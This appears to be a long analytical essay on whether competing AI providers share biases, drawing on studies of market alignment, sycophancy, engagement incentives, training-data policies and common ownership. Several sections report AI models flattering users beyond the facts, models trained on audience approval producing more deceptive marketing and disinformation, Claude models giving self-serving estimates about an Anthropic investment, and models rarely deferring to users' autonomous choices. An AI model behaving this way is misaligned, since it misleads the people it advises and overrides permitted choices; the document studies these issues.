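These nine models are a poor stand-in for nine competitors. OpenAI made six of them and AI21 Labs made the other three, all before the spring of 2023. Four were base models, which learn to continue internet text but haven't had the training on human feedback that chatbots get. Santurkar and colleagues found that the base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people with lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to those of liberals and people with high incomes. So some of the variety that helped the mixes may have come from different stages of training rather than different companies.

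All nine models also matched some of the same groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. A respondent from one of these groups couldn't have found a good match by switching models.

### Which groups fit worst

In their 2026 paper, Collina and colleagues used the same nine models but treated demographic groups as the users. They took questions from a 2017 survey on gender and health and a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy. A group's utility for an answer was the share of its members who gave that answer.

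The fit again improved with more models, but some groups remained harder to match. Among political ideologies, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. The hardest religious group to match was Protestants in the 2017 survey and agnostics in the 2021 survey, and the hardest income group in 2021 was people earning $100,000 or more. The worst-fitting groups had errors 5 to 20 percent above the average for their category.

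This tested weak market alignment, which also requires each provider's interests to split into separate parts, one for each user. Collina and colleagues defined a provider's utility as an equal average over the groups, so it met that requirement automatically, but real companies' interests might not.

Strong market alignment, which requires each provider's utility to be a mix of the users' utilities, was harder to satisfy. Its fitting error was 30 to 40 percent larger, although the two errors are not strictly comparable because the calculations fit different things. The guarantee for each user is the benchmark minus 2ε/λ*, where ε is the error and λ* is the largest weight that any provider in the mix gives that user. With only one model, 1/λ* for the worst-covered ideological group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000 across models. Even at 7, an error of 0.05 would put that group's guarantee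 0.7 below its benchmark.

Adding one or two models reduced this factor greatly, because different models covered different groups. Religious groups needed four or five models. Mormon and Jewish respondents relied heavily on particular models, so they could lose much of their protection if one of those models left the market.

### Simulated markets

The tests so far concern only the condition. Collina and colleagues studied the effects of competition by simulating markets with up to five or six providers, in which the user relies on whichever model serves her best. Two of the markets used invented utilities, and a third used MovieLens ratings, with each provider given the tastes of one genre's fans.

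Each provider began with the model it would deploy as a monopolist. The providers then took turns switching to models that were better for themselves and attractive enough to win the user, until none could gain by switching. Collina and colleagues also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

She never got less than the theorem guarantees, and she usually got more. In a few markets where the condition held only approximately, the worst equilibrium gave her exactly the guaranteed amount, so no better general guarantee is possible. A smaller alignment error strongly predicted a better result. Adding a second provider often helped considerably. In about a quarter of the MovieLens markets, taking turns led to a better result than the worst equilibrium.

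One of the invented markets shows the effect of a shared bias. It has three states, each with a different right action, which is worth 0.92 to the user. A fourth, cautious action is worth 0.78 to her in every state. Two of the five providers get 0.70 when she takes the cautious action and only 0.10 when she takes the right one. If these two are the only providers, both can deploy useless models, and she takes the cautious action and gets 0.78.

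A third provider gets 0.95 when she takes the right action in the first state. If it joins the first two, it will tell her when she is in that state. Assuming the states are equally common, this raises her average in the worst equilibrium to about 0.83. The third provider doesn't help her in the other two states, where all three still prefer the cautious action to the right one.

### Could the tests have found a shared bias?

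The ETHICS test could not have detected a bias in GPT-4.1 mini, because the same model also simulated the user. If the model is too lenient about broken promises, for example, so is the simulated user, and the bias doesn't count as an error. The test shows that a mix of reworded prompts can imitate the original prompt, which is much easier than matching a person.

MovieLens is more informative because the ratings came from people. The simple average of 100 variants did worse than the best single variant. If the variants' errors had been independent and centred on zero, as in the theory of developers who miss at random, the average would have had about a hundredth of a typical variant's squared error. The variants must therefore have shared a large part of their error.

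That common part isn't necessarily harmful. If every variant rated every film half a star too low, the average would fit badly but still lead to the right recommendations. The market alignment condition allows for such an offset by adding a constant to the mix, but the fits in this test had no constant. The result shows that equal weights did not cancel the errors, but not how much of the remaining error would affect a user's choices.

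The film ratings in the simulated market contain a bias that slightly affects choices. All six groups of genre fans rated *The Silence of the Lambs* above *Pulp Fiction*, by between 0.01 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average user preferred *Pulp Fiction*, by 0.84 to 0.83. No mix of the six groups' ratings with non-negative weights can reproduce that preference. Following the fans would lower the average user's rating of the chosen film by only 0.01, but the pattern would be the same if the stakes were high.

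The average error can also be small when one error is large. Suppose a mix matches the user perfectly in 99 rows of a table of 100 and is off by 0.5 in the last. The root mean squared error, the 2026 paper's measure, is only 0.05. But the theorem depends on the largest error, so it gives her no guarantee. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a small average error is necessary for the condition to hold but not sufficient.

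A more basic problem is that all the tests on language models use the models' answers as a proxy for the companies' interests. In the theory, a model's answers are part of its provider's strategy. The two drug makers want opposite things but end up deploying equally honest models, so an auditor who compared the models' answers would find no difference. A company could also profit from keeping people online even if its model answered opinion polls exactly as its users would. Using answers makes more sense when the worry is that training has given the AI itself unintended goals.

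### What a better audit would measure

Collina and colleagues end their first paper by asking how to test whether an existing set of models satisfies the condition. Applying their own method to current models from different companies, and to decisions that matter to users, would be a good start. For each user, an auditor would find the non-negative weights and the constant that best reproduce her preferences, then examine the remaining error.

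The leftover can reveal a bias that providers share. In the earlier example of a user deciding whether to spend another hour online, her providers are all biased towards continuing, and the least-squares fit gives their common utility a weight of 0.77 and adds 0.12.

| Choice | User | Providers | Best fit | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, good hour | 1 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Stop, good hour | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
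| Continue, bad hour | 0 | 0.6 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| Stop, bad hour | 1 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The leftover is largest for bad hours, when the user wants to stop much more than the fit predicts. A hundred providers with the same interests would produce the same leftovers. Adding the opposed provider, which prefers that she stop, would reduce them all to zero.

In any fit of this kind, moving choices from options with a negative leftover to options with a positive one helps the user but doesn't benefit any provider. The reverse move hurts her without making any provider worse off. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a harmful change like this must exist when the condition fails. The auditor can therefore use the leftover to find a specific change to investigate. If the leftover is similar for many users, the market has a shared bias that affects all of them.

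The auditor should also fit the weights in two other ways. The first minimises the largest gap instead of the squared error, which gives the ε in the theorem. The second allows negative weights. If this greatly improves the fit, the models' answers are related to what the user wants, but some are related in the opposite direction, and competition doesn't turn that opposition into good advice.

The audit should cover behaviour as well as opinions, because a model may not act on the preferences it states. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers a choice between tasks and made them perform the one they chose.

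An auditor can also test for bias by changing who benefits from a piece of advice. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, while mentioning an investment the user was considering. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic, which makes them, than when it was in OpenAI. The user's plans don't affect the true probability, so the difference indicates a bias. Comparing an investment in any AI company with one in another industry could reveal a bias that several providers share.

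### An audit of models from six companies

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt so far in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*. They gave the same ten dilemmas to 1,649 American adults and to 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Each dilemma set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. People and models answered each dilemma twice, once with the options in each order, and only consistent answers counted. The models also answered 20 paraphrases of every dilemma. Each person's or model's profile is the share of answers that favoured each value.

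Mitic and colleagues found that the convex hull of the models' profiles was only about 2 percent as large as that of the people's. The profiles vary in four dimensions, so this corresponds to about 39 percent of the people's range in each direction. Part of the difference arises because there were far more people than models. The models' hull was typically 23 percent as large as that of a random group of 23 people measured just as imprecisely.

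The gap had a clear direction. In all four dilemmas that involved autonomy, models chose it much less often than people did.

| What respecting autonomy meant | People who chose it | Models' answers that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a satirical sketch as its author wanted it | 74% | 30% |
| Optimising a drone exactly as requested | 55% | 14% |
| Planning a cancer patient's alternative treatment without challenging the decision to stop chemotherapy | 38% | 1% |
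| Writing a resignation letter at once for someone who had a bad day | 36% | 2% |

Mitic and colleagues also report that 60 percent of people gave autonomy more weight than any model did, so no weighted average of the models can match those people exactly. The 60 percent figure mainly reflects how rarely the models chose autonomy. The highest weight any model gave it was 0.16, and a person who chose it in just two of the ten dilemmas would have a weight of at least 0.2. Someone who picked a value at random in each dilemma, and stuck to it when asked again, would exceed the models' maximum about 69 percent of the time. Many of the 60 percent may be only slightly outside the models' range.

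The companies' models differed. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in the audit never chose autonomy in about 80 usable trials each, while xAI's Grok 4 chose it in 27 of 73. In five of the six model families, newer versions gave autonomy less weight than older ones. Audits therefore need repeating as companies release new models, and testing a model this way costs at most a few dollars.

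Other comparisons found that models leaned the same way. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries. In English, all the models favoured secular values over traditional ones and self-expression over security, and their range covered only 41 percent of the people's preferences. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that most leading models were closest to a set of values held by only 10.5 percent of respondents to an international survey.

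These studies measured how models answer by default, but users who know what to ask for may be able to get different answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time. When they asked for four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent.

It is also unclear whether the models' reluctance to defer to people's choices harms anyone. Participants in the autonomy study judged which answer was better AI behaviour in someone else's situation, not which advice they would later be glad to have received. A patient may benefit from hearing about the risks of stopping chemotherapy, and most participants agreed with the models on that dilemma. None of the ten dilemmas set the user's interests against the provider's income, as a decision about whether to keep using a chatbot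 would.

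## Do rival providers share a pull towards engagement and flattery?

AI companies make money from people who keep using their chatbots. This can give rival providers the same bias even if they have no stake in anything else their users do.

The persuasion model leaves this income out. Adding it would help a user who always recognised the best AI model. But if some answers appeal to her more than they benefit her, this income rewards every provider for giving those answers.

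### A bias that comes from users' choices

Suppose a user asks several chatbots about a quarrel with her sister that was partly the user's fault. The numbers in the table are invented ratings of two possible replies.

| Reply | Appeal at the time | Benefit in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Suppose a user goes back to whichever chatbot gave her the more appealing reply. A provider can win her from frank rivals by flattering her, and will lose her if it stays frank while its rivals flatter her. A provider without rivals would keep her either way, so competition creates the problem here.

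For providers that want only the user's business, the shared bias is an answer's appeal minus its benefit, which is −0.2 for the frank reply and 0.3 for the flattering one. They all have this bias because they all depend on the same user's choices. A new provider that earns money the same way has it too.

Competition increases flattery only up to a limit. Suppose that an amount of flattery f lowers a reply's benefit to the user by f² but adds 0.6f to the user's pleasure at the time. The reply's appeal then changes by 0.6f − f², which is greatest when f is 0.3. Above 0.3, more flattery makes the reply less appealing, even to a user who chooses on impulse. Competition pushes every provider to 0.3 and keeps it there, so if this argument is right, providers will all flatter users by a similar amount, and that amount won't keep rising.

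*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies come to depend on appealing to users in the moment. Developers train models on people's ratings of single replies, while usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued use. Companies rarely learn whether a conversation later helped. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that users' regret about time spent on online platforms has a deeper cause than any one company's incentives. A provider that sincerely wanted to please its users could make the same mistake as one that wanted only their money, if it judged what they wanted by what they clicked on.

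### Competing for scarce attention

Competition can make products worse even when users know exactly what they are getting. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models free platforms that earn money from attention and choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is worth less to the user overall, but once she has joined, she gains more from each extra minute on it. She sees how addictive every platform is, decides which ones to join, and then divides her time among them.

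A user may leave a platform that is too addictive, and she is more willing to leave when she has alternatives. But once she has joined several platforms, she spends the most time on the most addictive one, so each platform has a reason to be more addictive than the others. Which effect is stronger depends on how much time she has.

In one of Ichihashi and Kim's examples, a user who spends time a on a platform with addictiveness d gets 1 − e^(d − a) from it, and each unit of time costs her 0.5. Solving the example for two amounts of available time gives these results:

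| Time available | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When the user has little time, she spends all of it on a single platform even if it isn't addictive, so the platform gains nothing by becoming addictive. With two platforms competing for that same time, both become addictive. If neither did, she would get 0.19. When she has more time, a single platform gains by keeping her for longer, so it becomes more addictive until she is about to leave. In that case, a rival helps her by making it more attractive to leave.

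The harm from competition arises only if users can join several platforms. If they can join just one, competition removes the addictiveness completely, because each platform has to win them over when they sign up. Someone with a yearly subscription to one assistant is close to this case, unlike someone who switches between four free chatbots all day.

Users can't solve the problem by limiting their own time. One person's limit doesn't change how a platform designs a service for millions, so in the model nobody sets a limit, although everyone could gain if they all did. The platforms would also earn more by agreeing to cap addictive features, if those features are expensive enough to develop.

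### Why a frank provider may not expose the others

A provider might hope to win customers by telling them how its rivals exploit them. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), use an example with two hotels to explain why this can fail. Each hotel spends $100 to provide a room. Hilton charges $80 and makes up the difference from guests who spend $20 on parking, phone calls and other extras they didn't consider when booking. Its rival, Transparent, charges $100, includes the extras, and warns everyone about Hilton's prices.

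A guest who heeds the warning can stay at Hilton and avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone. If she would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, Hilton costs her $90 in all, which is still less than Transparent. The warning helps her and costs Hilton money, but it brings Transparent no customers, so neither hotel has a reason to give it.

Gabaix and Laibson call this the *curse of debiasing*. Hidden prices can persist if the share of customers who overlook the extras is greater than the cost of avoiding them divided by their price. In this example, that ratio is one half. Adding competitors or making advertising free doesn't change this.

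A chatbot company that warned people about flattery could have the same experience, because those people could keep their usual chatbot and ask it for criticism. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and found users doing this, some by giving ChatGPT a different persona and others by rewording their requests. A company that taught people these techniques would be improving its rival's product. The comparison with hotels is closest when the flattering chatbot is free or cheap because its provider earns money from the extra use that flattery encourages.

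### Users' preference for chatbots that agree with them

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts justify. Experiments on it have found that what appeals to users differs from what seems to be good for them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

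Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 people read a flattering or frank reply to an invented conflict and answered as if the conflict were their own. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25 percent higher on how right they had been and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people and a 49 percent difference between models and people.

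In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic assistant. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The other 45.4 percent may be enough customers to sustain a provider that flatters less.

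Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Users of a sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

These effects were small, and some users may have good reasons to want affirmation. Noshin and colleagues found that people who were isolated or dealing with trauma often sought affirmation from ChatGPT for emotional support. If affirming replies help these users, their preference for them isn't a bias.

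### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from an audience's choices. They had two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions.

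"Moloch's Bargain" (El and Zou, 2025) reports that when language models were trained to compete for the approval of simulated audiences, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. This happened even though the models were instructed to remain truthful.

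Some of these figures pair one model's gain with another model's harm, or combine two training methods. The next table uses one training method throughout and compares each model with its untrained version.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of harm | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
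| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most messages remained free of these problems, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Every other kind of harm that El and Zou measured became more common in both models.

The simulated people saw only the competing messages, with no product description or news story to check them against, so they were like a user who can't tell good advice from bad. The models wrote for sellers and candidates, and no companies competed for users, so the experiment shows the effect of learning from approval rather than of market competition. In the one case El and Zou checked, real people had similar tastes to the simulated ones, preferring the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons.

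### Evidence against a race to flatter

A larger experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), was more reassuring. Its 1,500 participants each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after a chat of about three minutes with an OpenAI model.

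The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But it still drew people's choices together, making the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who had no chat. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push choices further apart.

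When instructed to be more sycophantic, the chatbot no longer drew choices together to any significant extent, but it didn't push them apart either.

Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that the market was making chatbots more sycophantic. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. Sycophancy had not increased significantly since 2024. Participants in the experiment also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

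All 54 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so the eight companies' models are biased in the same direction, even if they aren't getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann compare the models by release date, not by company, so it's unclear whether some companies' models are consistently less sycophantic.

Some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study reported that Claude or Gemini had criticised work that ChatGPT praised. Such comparisons can help a user find a less flattering chatbot, but they can't reveal flattery that all chatbots share.

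### How the findings fit together

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a frank one, while Ibrahim and colleagues mainly compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. For their main result, Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one and still better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest this, since their chatbot did less good when it was more sycophantic.

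The theory of competition uses a perfectly aligned provider as its benchmark, so the comparison with a frank chatbot is the more relevant one. Conlon and Schwardmann's results show that current chatbots can help people make decisions. But their experiment didn't include a frank chatbot, so it doesn't show how much more an aligned one would help.

People preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral or frank one, but they didn't prefer an extremely sycophantic chatbot to an ordinary one. Both results would be expected if flattery adds to a chatbot's appeal only up to a point and providers are already close to that point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level of flattery that users like. If so, the lack of an upward trend doesn't rule out a shared bias. But the data can't show that users' choices caused the common level of flattery,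 because similar training methods could have the same effect.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Someone who is told she was right about a quarrel hears something pleasant about herself, while someone dividing her savings has less pride at stake and more to gain from facts she had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where a user's identity or self-image is involved. They also found that participants were more likely to want AI advice on tasks with a correct answer and less likely to want it on moral ones.

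Competition should therefore work better for factual questions than for personal ones. A user who gets a wrong answer about her taxes may find out and change provider, but she is less likely to find out that a chatbot was wrong about her sister.

### Does it matter how providers earn their money?

Ichihashi and Kim also considered platforms that charge a fixed price for access. These platforms earn nothing from extra attention, so they choose not to be addictive at all. The user isn't always better off, because she has to pay. Suppose she has one unit of time, loses nothing by spending it, and has two platforms to spend it on. Under the formula in their example, her net benefit is 0.56 if the platforms are free and addictive, but only 0.48 if she pays for two that aren't addictive.

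A flat monthly fee gives an AI company a reason to keep conversations short, because each reply uses computing power the company pays for. But the company also needs users to renew, and frequent users are probably more likely to do so. A fee for each use, which is common when businesses buy access to a model, rewards the company for longer exchanges.

Advertising rewards a provider for users' time and can also give it a stake in what they buy. AI companies took different positions on advertising in early 2026. In January, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised that the advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that its more expensive plans would not carry them. In February, Anthropic said it would keep advertisements out of Claude, partly because they would give it a reason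 to maximise the time people spend using Claude. It relies on subscriptions and business customers instead. Google was already showing advertisements alongside AI-generated answers in its search engine, and Meta, which offers a free assistant, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising.

Companion products tie a provider's income most closely to users' attachment. Replika sells subscriptions to an AI friend, and xAI added animated companions to its chatbot Grok in July 2025. A flat fee protects users less here, because users attached to a companion have a strong reason to renew. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, even though it remembered nothing between conversations.

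These differences could help users who are deciding how much time to spend with AI. A company that loses money on long conversations has a reason to want them shorter, while one that sells advertisements wants them to continue. As in the earlier example of another hour online, one provider with the opposite bias could be enough to get users honest advice, as long as it doesn't care more about renewals than about saving computing power.

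Differences in how providers make money do less to counter flattery. People who pay for a chatbot and people who see advertisements in one both decide whether to come back based on how good the answers seem. Anthropic refuses advertisements, but its models were among the 54 that all favoured the user's initial leaning.

Business customers are a partial exception. A company that buys an AI model to write software can test the code it produces, so the model it prefers is more likely to be the one that serves it best. This gives the provider a reason to make the model good at programming, but not to make it frank when an employee asks for advice about a quarrel with her sister.

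Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer an opt-in mode designed for the user's long-term well-being. The provider would judge the mode by later results, such as whether the user regretted a decision or made progress towards a goal. She could also choose whether the assistant simply carries out her requests, thinks them through with her, or challenges her.

Such a mode would let her choose frankness before a quarrel, when she may want it more than she does during one. Ichihashi and Kim interpret their model similarly, with a far-sighted self that decides which services to join and a short-sighted self that decides how long to spend on them. A provider would escape the shared bias if its income depended mainly on the first decision. A yearly subscription to a frank assistant comes close, but the user must still want to renew after a year of hearing things she didn't like.

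## What other interests do providers share: data, investors and governments?

Rival AI companies all want their users' attention. They also want users' conversations, because the messages are useful training data. Some share investors and suppliers, and all have to satisfy governments.

### What happens to a conversation

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. All six appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's written policies didn't mention the practice, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its chatbot. The table shows the policies as of May 2025, except for Anthropic's, which include a change it announced that August.

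| Company | Clear way to opt out of training | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | No |
| Meta | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

Even the companies in the "no" rows appear to keep some chats for longer, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google deletes chats after 18 months by default, but keeps them for three years if human reviewers have read them. Microsoft's policy was stricter than the others in some respects. The company said it removed names, phone numbers and similar details before training, and didn't train on uploaded files or the chats of signed-in users under 18.

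Until 2025, Anthropic was the exception because it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow training, and King and colleagues class the new arrangement as training by default with an opt-out. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It said the data would improve its models' coding, analysis and reasoning and make its detection of harmful content more accurate. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the policy in force since January 2026 has the same default and also lets Anthropic train on chats it has flagged for safety review or users have submitted as feedback, even if those users have opted out.

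The company that differed most from its rivals adopted their default. This is consistent with providers falling behind if they do without users' data, but a single case can't establish why the company did so.

### Why competition may not protect users' data

Each company wants users' data for itself. This kind of interest can lead providers to treat users better, as it did when each wanted a user's extra hours for its own model, but only if users can tell which provider treats them better. Users can judge an answer to some extent, but they can't see what a company does with their question afterwards. The written terms don't help much, since King and colleagues had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

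Data also improves the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on chats gives each user 3 units of benefit from a better chatbot and 5 units of harm from lost privacy, but users are aware of only 2 units of the harm. A provider that stops training on chats then seems 1 unit worse than its rivals, and its users leave. Every provider therefore keeps training, and every user is 2 units worse off than if none of them did. If users were aware of 4 units of the harm, a provider that stopped would seem 1 unit better and would win them all.

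A user who knows about the opt-out can do better than either, because she keeps her privacy and still gets a model improved by other people's chats. The default therefore mainly harms people who would object to it but never change it. It doesn't obviously harm users as a whole, because the improvement would disappear if everyone opted out. If the loss of privacy were only 1, users would be better off with training than without it, even though each would prefer to be the one who opts out.

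Opting out doesn't stop other people from revealing things about you. A woman who asks a chatbot about her hereditary illness also tells the company something about her sister. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can lead people to accept too little in return for their data.

Suppose full information about each of two sisters is worth $100 to an online platform. The elder sister values her privacy at $50 and the younger at $200, and each sister's data reveals 81 percent of the information about the other. If the elder expects the younger to sell her data, she has only 19 percent of her privacy left to lose, so she will sell her own data for $9.50. By the same reasoning, the younger will sell hers for $38. The platform pays $47.50 for information worth $200 to it, and the sisters lose privacy worth $250. Together, the platform and the sisters would be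 $50 better off if neither sister had sold her data.

Acemoglu and colleagues then add a second platform. The market works well if people's data are unrelated, but competition often fails to help if they are related. A platform might decline to buy data from people like the elder sister, but a rival can attract them by paying for it. Competition can raise the price people get for their data, but it can also split them between platforms, so that they lose the benefits of all using the same one. In some cases, the combined welfare of users and platforms is then lower than under a monopoly. The exception is a service that people value mainly because everyone else uses it. A rival can't lure away just a few of its users, and the threat that they will all leave together can keep the platform from buying data it shouldn't.

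The model is about platforms that profit from predicting what individuals will do. A language model trained on millions of chats may retain little about any one person, so the problem is probably smaller for training than for the profiles that chatbots build to personalise their answers. In another respect, the problem is worse for chatbots than the model implies. In the model, only the platform a person has joined learns about her, but a chatbot company can also learn about people who have never used its product and so can't protect themselves by switching.

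### Customers who get better terms

The same companies offer businesses more privacy. OpenAI doesn't train on organisations' data unless they opt in, and Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to its plans for companies, governments and schools, or to developers who build on its models. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which paying organisations get by default the privacy that consumers have to ask for or can't get.

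Data from a law firm's chats would be as useful to a provider as anyone else's, and probably more useful. But the firm gets better terms because it reads the contract, can sue if the provider breaks it, and may be worth millions of dollars a year to the provider. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, mentions data retention problems with the company's Fable model among the possible reasons for a weak third quarter. If that is right, business customers respond to data terms as the theory of competition requires.

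Individuals have alternatives too. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025 and promised not to train on its users' conversations. People can also run an open-weight model on their own computer without sending their chats to anyone. But in the numerical example, a private chatbot that gives slightly worse answers attracts only users who are aware of most of what they lose by using other chatbots. It protects those users but gives larger companies little reason to change their defaults.

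### Investors with stakes in several rivals

Four large technology companies have each invested in at least two of the three best-known independent American AI developers. One of the three, xAI, merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026.

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX (including xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 5% | 14.7% | – |
| Google | – | 13.7% | About 4% |
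| Microsoft | About 27% | Up to $5 billion pledged | – |
| Nvidia | $30 billion announced | Up to $10 billion pledged | Just under 1% |

The percentages for Anthropic come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* and are what the company expected after its stock-market listing in November 2026. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites the *Financial Times* for Amazon's share of OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced Nvidia's investment. The SpaceX stakes are calculated from share counts in Root's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX holdings revealed*. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) gives Microsoft's 27 percent, which may not reflect the shares OpenAI sold to new investors earlier in the year. Microsoft and Nvidia made their pledges to Anthropic in November 2025.

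Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with these developers by offering AI models of their own. Ordinary shareholders' interests may overlap even more. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most institutional investors would in effect hold all the big AI companies, as an index fund does.

Economists call this *common ownership* and worry that it weakens competition. Suppose a customer is worth $10 to whichever company she uses, and Anthropic could win her from OpenAI by spending $4 on a better model. Anthropic would gain $6. But an investor with equal shares in both companies would lose their share of the $4, because the $10 would only move from one company to the other.

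Unequal stakes have a weaker effect. A dollar of OpenAI's profit is worth about a third as much to Amazon as a dollar of Anthropic's. If Anthropic acted purely in Amazon's interest, it would count a $10 loss to OpenAI as a $3.40 loss, and improving its model would still bring a net gain of $2.60.

Anthropic has little reason to act in Amazon's interest, though. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has no board seat and can't send an observer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Similarly, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, not Microsoft, appoints OpenAI's board.

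### Does common ownership weaken competition in practice?

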